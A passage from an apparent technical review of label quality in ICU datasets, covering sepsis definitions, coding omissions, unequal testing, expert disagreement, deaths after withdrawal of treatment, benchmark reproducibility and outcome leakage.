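| Neither | 44.5% | 6.7% |

The original SOFA score and SOFA-2 gave different labels to about one patient in ten, and the calculated kappa is 0.79. Most patients flagged only by SOFA-2 were flagged because of its new lung and kidney criteria. SOFA-2 also gives fewer points for small doses of norepinephrine, which removed the label from some patients. Among patients on norepinephrine whom only the original score flagged, 54% to 74%, depending on the database, were receiving no more than 0.1 µg/kg/min.

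The onset time changed more often than the sepsis label. Of the 33,701 patients with sepsis under both scores, only 61% had their onset in the same hour. Onset was earlier under SOFA-2 in 23% and later in 16%. For a model that predicts sepsis within the next few hours, these shifts can change many labels even though the final diagnosis is the same.

Zhu and colleagues cite the higher mortality of the two groups on which the scores disagree, and recommend that researchers calculate both scores for now. But higher mortality doesn't show that those patients had sepsis. Organ failure makes death more likely whatever its cause, so patients with bleeding or heart failure would also die more often than patients whose organs were working. Mortality also gives little reason to prefer SOFA-2. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1*, which uses MIMIC-IV, eICU and a third centre, found that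 SOFA-2 was no better overall than SOFA-1 at ranking the risk of death among sepsis patients who received blood-pressure drugs or similar treatment on their first day.

The choice of baseline probably matters more than the version of the score. Using the original score, 82% of patients with a suspected infection met Sepsis-3 in the Boston comparison, and 49% did in Zhu and colleagues' data. The Boston researchers counted any score of at least 2, while Zhu and colleagues required a rise of two points above the patient's lowest score so far. The hospitals and time windows also differ, but are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

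Only 22 of the 208 eICU hospitals had electronic culture results, so Zhu and colleagues defined infection in eICU using billing codes for infection combined with antibiotics. They tested this method in MIMIC-IV, where 88.2% of the sepsis cases it found also met the usual culture-based rule. This figure is a positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that the reference confirms. It does not measure how many culture-based cases the method missed, so the eICU labels could be far less complete than 88.2% suggests.

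### Sepsis codes and chart review

Chart review checks labels against a reader's judgment rather than another automatic rule. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) compared billing codes with clinical criteria similar to the CDC's definition, based on cultures, several days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. Reviewers then read a sample of medical records and judged whether each patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The study's figures do not come from MIMIC or eICU specifically.

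| Label | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sepsis codes | 32.3% | 75.2% |
| Clinical criteria | 69.7% | 70.4% |

If 1,000 patients have sepsis, the codes identify 323 of them and wrongly flag about 107 other patients. The clinical criteria identify 697 and wrongly flag about 293. They therefore flag 990 patients in total, close to the true number, but they miss 303 cases and nearly a third of their positive labels are wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity is wide, from 52.9% to 92.0%.

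Hospitals' use of sepsis codes also changed over time. Between 2009 and 2014, the incidence of sepsis rose by 10.3% a year according to the codes but hardly changed according to the clinical criteria. Mortality fell by 7.0% a year among patients with a sepsis code and by 3.3% a year among those who met the clinical criteria. The most likely explanation is that hospitals began to code milder cases. If Boston followed the national trend, patients with a sepsis code in 2012 were less severely ill, on average, than those in 2009, and a model trained on the earlier codes will overestimate the later patients' risk.

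Coding also differs between hospitals. *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction* (2019) concludes that the accuracy of billing data varies too much for fair comparisons of hospitals' sepsis rates and outcomes. This is a particular problem for eICU, where a model can learn how thoroughly each hospital codes sepsis, much as a model fitted on MIMIC-III can learn which charting software the ICU used.

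Chronic illness can look like new organ failure and cause false positives. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*, wrote a rule that accounts for such conditions and tested it at three Maryland hospitals. Physicians who reviewed cases flagged by the rule confirmed sepsis in 79% of them. Reviewing flagged cases takes little work because most of them are real, but it can't measure sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity also requires reading the charts of patients the rule did not flag, and in most hospital populations very few of those patients have sepsis.

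Reviewers also make errors, and when a condition is rare, a few errors can make an accurate label appear inaccurate. Suppose a label is perfect and 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A reviewer who is wrong about 5% of patients in each group will confirm 95 of the 100 cases and wrongly diagnose sepsis in 45 of the other 900 patients. The label identifies only 95 of the reviewer's 140 cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 68% instead of 100%.

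An error rate of 5% is optimistic. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, cite studies that report variation of 5% to 40% within and between medical observers, although much of that work concerns images. Reviewers' errors can also make a label look more accurate than it is. A reviewer sees only what the staff recorded, so if nobody noticed an infection, the code and the reviewer will probably both miss it.

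### Missing codes in MIMIC-III

Nobody has checked all of MIMIC-III's codes by hand. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimate that this would take two coders about 115 weeks and cost about $316,000. Instead, they used simple rules to find the lists of diagnoses that most discharge summaries contain. They then trained a program to match the listed diagnoses to the 400 most common codes, and looked for diagnoses that had no matching code in the database.

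A qualified clinical coder and a doctoral student checked up to ten of these apparent omissions for each code, 1,580 in all. They judged the program's choice correct in 88% of cases, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.8. For the ten most common codes in MIMIC-III, the rate of apparent omissions ranged from 0 to 35%. It was 16% (3,312 cases) for high blood pressure, the most common code.

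These percentages seem to be relative to the codes already in the database, since 3,312 is 16% of 20,700, roughly the number of admissions that have the code. As a share of all documented cases, the 16% becomes 14% (3,312 of about 24,000) and the 35% becomes 26%. The true figures could be higher, because the program read only the summary's diagnosis list.

Sepsis and septicemia were among the listed conditions that most often lacked a matching code. Some of these cases are probably not real omissions. If a doctor wrote "sepsis" and the coder chose the code for severe sepsis, the program could report the plain sepsis code as missing even though the patient had a more specific one. Searle and colleagues acknowledge this problem for septicemia. A researcher who accepts any sepsis code as a positive label will miss fewer cases than the study's results suggest.

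They also found that longer diagnosis lists had more missing codes, with a correlation of 0.50. A longer list gives more chances for an omission, so this correlation doesn't prove that coders miss a larger share of diagnoses in complicated patients. It is plausible that they do, though, because coders work under time pressure. If so, the noise in a coded label would be instance-dependent, with the most errors among the sickest patients.

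### Patients nobody tested

Many labels need a test result. Under Sepsis-3, a patient without a culture doesn't count as having a suspected infection, so the rule labels her 0 even if she has sepsis. In Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, the observed label equals the true outcome if the patient was tested and 0 if not, so every error is a missed case, assuming the test is accurate.

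Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected patients in the first group and 60 in the second. The noise rate among infected patients is therefore 20% in the first group and 40% in the second, and the recorded prevalence is 8% and 6%. A model trained on these labels can learn to predict a lower risk for the second group. If doctors then use its predictions to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer patients in the second group.

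Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" only for a lower rate among patients with the same risk. The distinction matters because a group may be tested less only because fewer of its members are ill.

Researchers looked for disparate censorship in version 1.0 of MIMIC-IV, using 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive blood counts, basic metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a blood test for heart failure. The results cover all hospital admissions, not only ICU stays, and don't prove undertesting because each patient's true risk is unknown.

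Besides cultures, the sepsis label depends on blood gases, platelet counts and creatinine, and a missing result usually adds nothing to the SOFA score. If Black patients with the same illness get fewer tests, they are less likely to meet both parts of Sepsis-3.

The effect of unequal testing on a model's ranking depends on how the groups differ. Chang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, it doesn't make the model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another if both groups have the same characteristics and the same relation between those characteristics and the disease. If only the characteristics differ, undertesting the lower-risk group does little harm because that group contains few cases to miss, but undertesting the higher-risk group can do more. If the relation to the disease differs, the ranking stays correct only if doctors test the highest-risk patients in each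 group first.

The researchers used simulations to show how large the effects can be. Each simulated patient had ten measurements and a risk score, and had the disease if the score was at least 5. The researchers tested everyone with the disease in one group. In the other, they gradually raised the testing threshold from 5 to 7, so doctors missed more cases. They trained models on the observed labels and evaluated them against the true ones.

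When the lower-risk group was undertested, the AUROCs of the two groups differed by at most 0.01. In another simulation, both groups had the same risk and the same signs of disease, but the AUROC of the undertested group still fell from 0.98 to 0.83 at the highest threshold. According to the theory, there would be no gap with unlimited data, but here undertesting left few labelled cases to learn from. When the signs of disease in that group also differed from those that led doctors to test, its AUROC fell to 0.72 in one version, while that of the fully tested group stayed at 0.98.

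### Correcting for missing tests

Training only on tested patients avoids false negatives, but it discards much of the data, and the model may fail on the kind of patient whom doctors rarely test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that keeps everyone. It works as follows:

1. Fit a first model of the disease to the tested patients only.
2. Fit a second model that estimates each patient's probability of having the test, s, from the patient's characteristics and group.
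3. Give each patient a provisional label, q. For tested patients this is the test result, and for the others it is the risk that the first model predicts.
4. Refit the first model to all patients, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

In step 4, the model sets each predicted risk, p, to minimise loss(q, p) + q × loss(o, s × p), where o is the observed label and the loss is small when a prediction is close to the label. The first term keeps p near the provisional label, q. The second term uses s × p, the predicted probability of a positive test, which should be low for a patient whose observed label is 0.

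For an untested patient with a provisional risk of 30%, the formula lowers the risk to about 24% if similar patients have a 90% chance of being tested, but only to 29% if they have a 10% chance. A missing test is therefore weak evidence of health when doctors would normally test such a patient, and almost no evidence when they rarely would. For tested patients, the best prediction is still the test result.

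Chang and Wiens tried the method on simulated data, with 20,000 patients each for training, tuning and testing, and on a sepsis task built from MIMIC-III. They measured bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves. On the simulated data, the method reduced this bias compared with the alternatives without lowering the overall area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Results on the sepsis task were similar.

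The MIMIC-III experiment used real patients but simulated testing policies, because nobody knows the true outcomes of patients whom doctors left untested. It therefore shows that the method can correct a known pattern of missing tests, but doesn't establish that it corrects the actual pattern at the Boston hospital where the data were collected. The method also assumes that a patient's group affects the disease only through the measured characteristics, and it provides no information about patients who have no chance of being tested.

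## Studies of expert disagreement and of deaths after treatment was withdrawn

Experts who read the same cases often disagree. For patients whose doctors stopped treatment, no expert can know what would have happened if it had continued.

### Eleven consultants, sixty cases

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied how a model changes when a different expert supplies the labels. Eleven ICU consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow had graded the same 60 cases. Each case was one hour of a patient's data, reduced to six values: adrenaline and noradrenaline doses, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathed, oxygen saturation, mean arterial pressure and heart rate. The grades ran from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability).

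The consultants' kappa, or agreement beyond chance, was 0.383. For comparison, suppose two doctors each sort 60 patients into stable and unstable:

| | Doctor 2: stable | Doctor 2: unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: stable | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Doctor 1: unstable | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The two doctors agree on 42 of 60 patients, or 70%. Each calls 60% of patients stable, so if their answers were unrelated they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. The level of agreement in the Glasgow result is therefore about the same as between these two doctors, who disagree on 30% of patients.

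This version, Cohen's kappa, works for two raters, while Fleiss' kappa, which was used to calculate the 0.383, works for more. Eleven consultants form 55 pairs, and if six of them choose A and five choose B, 25 pairs agree, or 45%. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all the cases and then corrects for chance. On the usual verbal scale for Fleiss' kappa, 0.383 is "fair", but on the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use for Cohen's kappa, the same number would be "minimal". In their basic forms, both versions count a disagreement between A and B the same as one between A and E.

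The consultants used the scale differently. One gave grade C to two of the 60 cases and E to six, while another gave C to 22 and E to one. The hospital's data don't include these patients' outcomes, so nobody can tell which consultant's grades were more accurate.

Experts outside Glasgow also disagree. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing breast lesions and 0.085 for clinicians identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. Reviewers who label charts for sepsis have to decide whether patients had infections such as pneumonia, so the labels may depend heavily on who reads the chart.

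### One model for each consultant

The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They tested all eleven models on 2,600 hours of data from HiRID, half from the last hour before a patient left the ICU alive and half from the last hour before a patient died in it. They chose HiRID over MIMIC-III because HiRID's patients were more like those in Glasgow. Staff gave adrenaline or noradrenaline in 40% of the Glasgow cases, 31.5% of HiRID admissions and 5.9% of MIMIC-III admissions.

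The models agreed less than the consultants had. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 over all pairs of models, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. Some of this disagreement probably comes from fitting each model to only 60 cases, which magnifies small differences in the labels. Agreement was also higher for deaths when the researchers combined predictions from the last five hours, but they warn that the consultants gave too few E grades to support firm conclusions about deaths.

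A common remedy for disagreement is to take a majority vote on each case. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared this with a vote among only the consultants whose labels were learnable, meaning that a model trained on some of a consultant's labels could predict the rest. Accuracy in this check ranged from 50% to 77%, and the selective vote included only consultants above 70%. On HiRID, the model trained on the full majority vote was right in 25.4% of cases and the model trained on the selective vote in 43.8%.

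They conclude that researchers should check learnability before seeking a consensus. The gap between the two votes' scores is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Only A counted as correct for a patient who left alive, and only E for one who died, so every B, C or D was marked wrong. A model that answered A every time would have scored 50%, more than either vote. Two of the consultants who apparently passed the threshold had the two models that correctly predicted the most discharges, so the selective vote may have scored higher largely because it used grade A more often. Its advantage was slight with looser cut-offs on the five-hour data.

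Learnability also measures consistency rather than skill. A consultant who graded every patient C would have perfectly learnable labels.

### Deaths that follow a decision

Suppose a man is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. On day 3 his doctors judge that he won't wake up, his family agrees to stop life support, and he dies an hour after staff remove the ventilator. His in-hospital mortality label is 1, which is correct because he died. But a researcher who wants to predict whether patients like him can recover needs to know what would have happened with continued treatment, and no chart or registry records that.

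In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate patients' potential for recovery. The study included 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and reached one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery unknown. The paper's abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after doctors limited or withdrew life support, but 564 of them died of organ failure or another arrest. The researchers included those 564 because doctors may have withheld some treatments.

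Groups of three or four specialists from a panel of 38 discussed each case. Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts divided | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.2% of cases | 47.9% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 26.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 12.9% | 1.3% |

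The paper's main finding is that 63.8% of these patients had some potential for recovery. That figure uses the 1% threshold and counts a patient if just one expert in the group was optimistic, so it would tend to rise with larger groups. With a 10% threshold, it is 14.2%. Still, these patients died, so even a small share of avoidable deaths would matter.

When the experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their typical answer didn't change, so most of the disagreement between them reflects real differences of opinion. Their estimates may be too low, because they knew that the patients had died and because they had learned to judge prognosis largely without seeing what continued treatment would have achieved.

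### Ten ways to label the same patients

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much the choice of label affects a model. They use "label indeterminacy" for cases where some labels are unknowable and researchers have no principled way to choose between methods of filling them in. Their data cover 2,676 cardiac arrest patients. The outcome is known for 1,026, and doctors withdrew treatment from the other 1,650. Three experts from the panel had rated 1,428 of those.

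The researchers trained ten random forests to predict recovery, each with a different way of labeling the patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The table gives each model's AUROC on patients with known outcomes. It also gives the share of patients with withdrawn treatment whose predicted chance of recovery was at most 1%. Doctors often use this threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment.

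| Label for withdrawn patients | AUROC, known outcomes | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| None (leave them out) | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| None, with extra weight for similar patients who stayed on treatment | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| No recovery | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| All three expert ratings, used separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
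| Average expert rating | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Most optimistic expert rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Expert rating, if all three fall on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Expert rating, if all three are 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Same, with extra weight as above | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The AUROCs are almost identical, yet one model predicts practically no chance for 52% of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, and another does so for 0.6%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers converted each expert rating to the top of its range, so a chance of 5% to 10% became 10%, which raises the expert-based predictions.

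That can't explain all of it, because the models also rank patients differently. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic ratings predicted a chance above 70%, and the model that copied the most similar patient predicted one below 5%. For another patient, these predictions were reversed.

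Comparing the extremes of ten models exaggerates the difference between any two. Few researchers have an expert panel, so they usually choose between counting deaths after treatment was withdrawn as failures to recover and leaving them out. Leaving them out of training, rather than counting them as failures, raised the predicted chance of recovery from 1% or less to above 10% for 111 patients (6.7%), and no patient moved the other way.

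A test on patients with known outcomes can't show which method is best. All ten models learned from such patients, so they predict their outcomes about equally well. The models differ most on patients whose treatment was withdrawn, and nobody can check those predictions. Giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on treatment helps only if such patients exist, and Schoeffer and colleagues found that some signs of brain damage led doctors to withdraw treatment almost every time.

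The usual mortality test in MIMIC or eICU, by contrast, includes deaths after treatment was withdrawn and scores them like any other death. A model can therefore improve its AUROC by predicting whose treatment doctors will withdraw, even if it gets no better at identifying who could have survived.

### Predictions that help bring themselves about

A model trained on deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment can cause more of them. Suppose 100 patients share a finding on a brain scan, and 20 of them would survive with continued treatment. Doctors stop treatment for 50 of the 100, regardless of each patient's chances, and all 50 die. Of the other 50, 10 survive. The recorded mortality is 90%, but it would have been 80% if all 100 had stayed on treatment.

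If 90 of 100 similar patients die, a model that fits their records well predicts a 90% risk for such patients. If the hospital then stops treatment for everyone with a predicted risk above 85%, the next 100 such patients all die, including 10 who would have lived under the old practice. Mortality in the new records is 100%, so a model retrained on them will predict an even higher risk.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a mathematical account of how a model can harm patients and still score well. Their example is a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, but they also benefit more from radiotherapy.

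With invented numbers, suppose 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones all get radiotherapy. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. A model that ranks the slow group as more likely to survive has an AUROC of 0.60, counting ties as half. The hospital then gives radiotherapy only to the slow group. Sixty of them still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because 20 more patients have died, all of them in the group the model ranked lower.

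van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, with two groups of patients, the AUROC can't fall if a hospital that used to treat everyone keeps an effective treatment only for the group with the better forecast. The reverse can also happen. If a hospital that treated nobody starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients, some of the predicted deaths don't occur and the AUROC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then withdraw one that was saving lives.

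Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, worsens in the radiotherapy example, where the model still predicts 40% survival for the fast group when only 20% survive. But it also worsens when a model helps, because using the model prevents outcomes that it predicted. The researchers prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed no group's outcomes. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to use it or not, then compares their patients' outcomes.

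Their proofs assume that every patient previously had the same treatment, but ICU patients differ in the life support they receive. The feedback also occurs only if doctors act on the forecasts, which they seem not to have done in SUPPORT's trial. The danger is therefore greatest where a hospital ties a treatment decision directly to a predicted risk.

### Treatment limits in MIMIC, eICU and SUPPORT

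Doctors can limit treatment to different degrees. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, but they can still give other treatment. Under "comfort measures only", staff relieve symptoms and no longer try to prolong life.

The best evidence for MIMIC comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where its data were collected. In *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023) studied ICU patients there, excluding cardiac surgery, between July 2019 and December 2020, within the years MIMIC-IV covers. For eICU, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) counted treatment limits that staff entered within 24 hours of ICU admission in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*.

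| Patients who died | Limit on treatment | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,259 at Beth Israel Deaconess | Comfort measures only, at death | 70% |
| 1,259 at Beth Israel Deaconess | Any limit, at death | 92% |
| 12,061 in eICU | Comfort measures only, in first 24 hours | 5% |
| 12,061 in eICU | Any limit, in first 24 hours | 33% |

The eICU figures are lower mainly because they omit every later order. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death was about 8 hours for white patients and 10 hours for Black patients. Many of these patients were probably already close to death when the decision was made, so the 70% is not the share of deaths that continued treatment would have prevented.

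Limits on treatment were also common in the years MIMIC-III covers. In *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death* (2019), Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues studied 6,436 patients who died within 30 days of ICU admission between 2002 and 2011. Fewer than 1% died after a failed attempt at resuscitation. The researchers infer that the vast majority died because curative treatment ended, but a do-not-resuscitate order alone would also explain why nobody attempted resuscitation. Among the less severely ill of these patients, the share with such an order on admission rose from 14% in 2002–2005 to 26% in 2008–2011.

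They also found that doctors used invasive treatment less over the decade, yet the patients who died did not die any sooner. This is some reassurance that stopping such treatment did not greatly shorten their lives. But everyone in the study had died, so it can't show whether other choices would have saved any of them.

*Further deliberating the relationship between do-not-resuscitate and the increased risk of death* cites SUPPORT's original finding that staff wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within 48 hours of death. This figure does not measure how many deaths followed the withdrawal of treatment.

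Units also differ in how readily they limit treatment. In eICU, the share of admissions with a treatment limit in the first 24 hours ranged from zero to 27.5% across units. The 20% of units with the most limits recorded them 2.9 times as often as the 20% with the fewest, even after Nyambod and colleagues balanced the two groups of patients on 12 characteristics. As with discharge to hospice, similar patients may therefore have different death labels depending on where they were treated.

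### How researchers handle these deaths

Most researchers count a death after treatment was withdrawn like any other death. In a model of recovery, this assumes that none of these patients would have recovered with continued treatment. The opposite assumption is just as extreme, because counting every uncertain death in Elmer and colleagues' data as a potential recovery would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%.

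Nyambod and colleagues tried another approach, excluding the 878 eICU admissions with an order for comfort measures in the first 24 hours. These were only 0.6% of admissions, but excluding them moved 18 of 162 units to a different quarter of a ranking by risk-adjusted mortality. Exclusion is harder to justify for a model that makes predictions about new patients. As Elmer and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance whose treatment will stop later, so results from the remaining patients may not apply to the people a doctor sees.

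Researchers can also add the limit to the model as a predictor. In eICU, this raised the AUROC of APACHE IVa, a standard severity score, from 0.866 to 0.876. The improvement comes partly from the doctors' judgment of the patient's prospects, as it does when SUPPORT models include do-not-resuscitate orders.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest reporting the usual scores on patients with known outcomes, then comparing how predictions for the remaining patients vary with the labeling method. MIMIC users could do a simple version of this by training one model with deaths under comfort measures and one without, and reporting how many patients' predicted risks differ substantially between the two.

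### When recorded death is the right target

Recorded death is the right label for some purposes. A hospital forecasting how many ICU beds it will need, or how many patients will die next month, should predict what will happen under its usual practice, including decisions to stop treatment.

Recorded deaths are also suitable for comparing ICUs, but whether to adjust for treatment limits is disputed. Nyambod and colleagues found that adding limits to the model moved 38 of 162 units into a different quarter of the mortality ranking. A fair comparison should adjust for limits if they reflect what patients want, but adjustment could excuse poor treatment if they partly reflect a unit's habits or the results of its own care. Nyambod and colleagues leave the question open.

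A death after treatment was withdrawn does not imply that the decision was a mistake. Elmer and colleagues note that families can reasonably choose to stop even when recovery is possible, for instance because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life. Continued treatment can also end in survival without consciousness. In their study, 94 patients left hospital alive but unresponsive, and a mortality label would count all of them as successes.

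The recorded label becomes misleading when doctors use the prediction to decide whether to continue treatment. A 90% risk of death may mean that 90% of similar patients died despite full treatment, or that doctors usually stopped treating them. A family deciding about life support needs to know which, but a model trained only on recorded deaths can't distinguish the two.

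## Attempts to reproduce benchmark results, and leakage of the outcome into the predictors

Researchers can tell whether a new model is better than an old one only if they test both in the same way, which studies using MIMIC often fail to do.

### Rebuilding 28 published studies

In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark examined whether published mortality studies describe their data well enough for others to rebuild it. They found 28 studies, containing 38 experiments, that used MIMIC to predict death. For each experiment, they applied the stated rules for choosing patients and compared the result with the published figures.

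In half of the experiments, the reproduced sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original. The largest difference was 11,767 patients, in a study that reported 10,202 patients when its selection rules gave 21,969. Many papers left out details such as the minimum length of stay or whether a patient's second ICU stay counted. Only 3 of the 28 papers had shared code.

A reconstructed cohort can be close to the original in size but still differ in its outcomes. The selection rules for one original cohort of 10,066 patients appear in full in a doctoral thesis, and one of the closest reconstructions had 10,696 patients. But 17.0% of the original patients had died within 30 days of leaving the ICU, compared with 6.4% of the reconstructed group. The difference may come from the study's restriction to "full code" patients, meaning those with no limits on treatment. The original may have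 excluded patients who had a limit early in their stay, while the reconstruction excluded anyone who ever had one. That would remove most deaths, since 92% of the patients who died in this hospital's ICUs in 2019 and 2020 had a limit by the time of death.

Johnson and colleagues then fitted two standard models, without tuning them, to each reconstructed dataset, using simple features such as the highest and lowest heart rate. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of experiments. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. They conclude that choosing and preparing the variables well matters a great deal and gets too little attention. However, some of the simple models had an easier label to predict, which weakens the comparison.

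### How an exclusion rule changes the label

One of the 28 studies predicted death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and 3.2% of its patients had that outcome. In the reconstruction, 16.9% did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that studies with such gaps had excluded patients who died in hospital, without saying so. Their own figures for this group show what the exclusion does to every 1,000 patients:

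| | Hospital deaths included | Hospital deaths excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | 1,000 | 878 |
| Died in hospital | 122 | 0 |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 47 | 47 |
| Positive labels | 169 (16.9%) | 47 (5.4%) |

The rule removes 12% of the patients but 72% of the positive labels. Without it, a model for "death after discharge" mostly predicts death in hospital. The scores fit this explanation. The original model had an AUROC of 0.76, and gradient boosting scored 0.87 on the reconstructed label, close to the 0.88 it scored on hospital deaths alone. (Some other difference must remain, because 5.4% is still above the published 3.2%.)

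Six of the 38 experiments have a gap of this kind, and gradient boosting "won" all six.

### Shared benchmarks

Several teams have since published code that gives every researcher the same patients, features and labels. The best known, *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017), uses 17 physiological variables from MIMIC-III and a fixed group of test patients. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) offers a larger set of variables from the same database, and *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2019) provides similar code for eICU. Yèche and colleagues cover HiRID.

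A later framework, Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), translates several databases into common variables so that the same definition can be applied to all of them. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) extends YAIB to models that are first trained on unlabeled records.

| Benchmark | Positive label | Main exclusions | Data used | Stays | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
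| Harutyunyan and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Death before hospital discharge | Under 18; more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units; under 48 hours | First 48 hours | 21,139 | 13.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Death in the ICU, or before hospital discharge | Under 15; later ICU stays; under 30 hours or over 10 days | First 24 hours | Up to 34,472 | About 7%, or 10% |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, eICU | Death before hospital discharge | 18 or under; fewer than 15 records; no discharge status; under 48 hours | First 24 or 48 hours | 30,680 | 8.4% before the 48-hour rule |
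| Yèche and colleagues, HiRID | Death in the ICU | Under 24 hours | First 24 hours | 14,962 | 8.4% |
| YAIB, MIMIC-IV | Death in the ICU | Under 30 hours | First 24 hours | 52,045 | 7.3% |

The death rates for MIMIC-Extract are estimates from its random forest's accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

All five benchmarks exclude short stays, which changes what the label means. In the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, "in-hospital mortality" means death in hospital among patients who spent at least 48 hours in the ICU. This rule halves the dataset, from 42,276 stays to 21,139, and removes everyone who died in the ICU in the first 48 hours. In HiRID, 2,062 patients have a recorded death, but the mortality task includes only about 1,250 of them. Most of the other 800 or so presumably died on their first day.

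HiRID also has 239 patients with an unknown discharge status. Yèche and colleagues label patients recorded as dead 1 and all others 0, so any of the 239 who stayed at least 24 hours count as survivors.

Small differences between the definitions can change a patient's label or exclude the patient altogether. *LLM4EHR* (2026) uses hospital death after at least 48 hours in the ICU as its label in MIMIC-IV, much like the MIMIC-III benchmark, but keeps the first ICU stay of an admission that has several. Suppose a woman leaves the ICU, returns a week later during the same admission and dies. Her label would be 1 in *LLM4EHR*, but the rules of Harutyunyan and colleagues would exclude her. If she died during the second ICU stay, an ICU mortality label for the first stay would be 0.

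*Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) offers five mortality labels for MIMIC-III, including death within a year of discharge. Researchers can reproduce the one-year label with the shared code, but it is not correct for MetaVision patients, who have only 90 days of follow-up.

Test populations differ even when every dataset uses the same definition. Under YAIB's rules, 5.5% of patients in eICU and 15.8% in AmsterdamUMCdb die in the ICU. In YAIB's sepsis-onset task, only 5.6% of MIMIC-IV stays are positive, compared with 49% in the Boston study of sepsis criteria. The rate is probably lower in YAIB because onset tasks exclude patients who arrive with sepsis.

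### How diagnosis codes leak the outcome

Leakage is information in the predictors that would not be known when the prediction is made. Diagnosis codes are a common source. Suppose a researcher wants to predict death in hospital from data collected in the first 24 hours in the ICU, and Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, dies there on day 6.

1. At hour 24, her chart contains pneumonia, low blood pressure and a raised lactate.
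2. On day 4 her kidneys fail, and on day 5 her heart stops. Staff restart it, but her family and doctors agree on comfort care, and she dies the next day.
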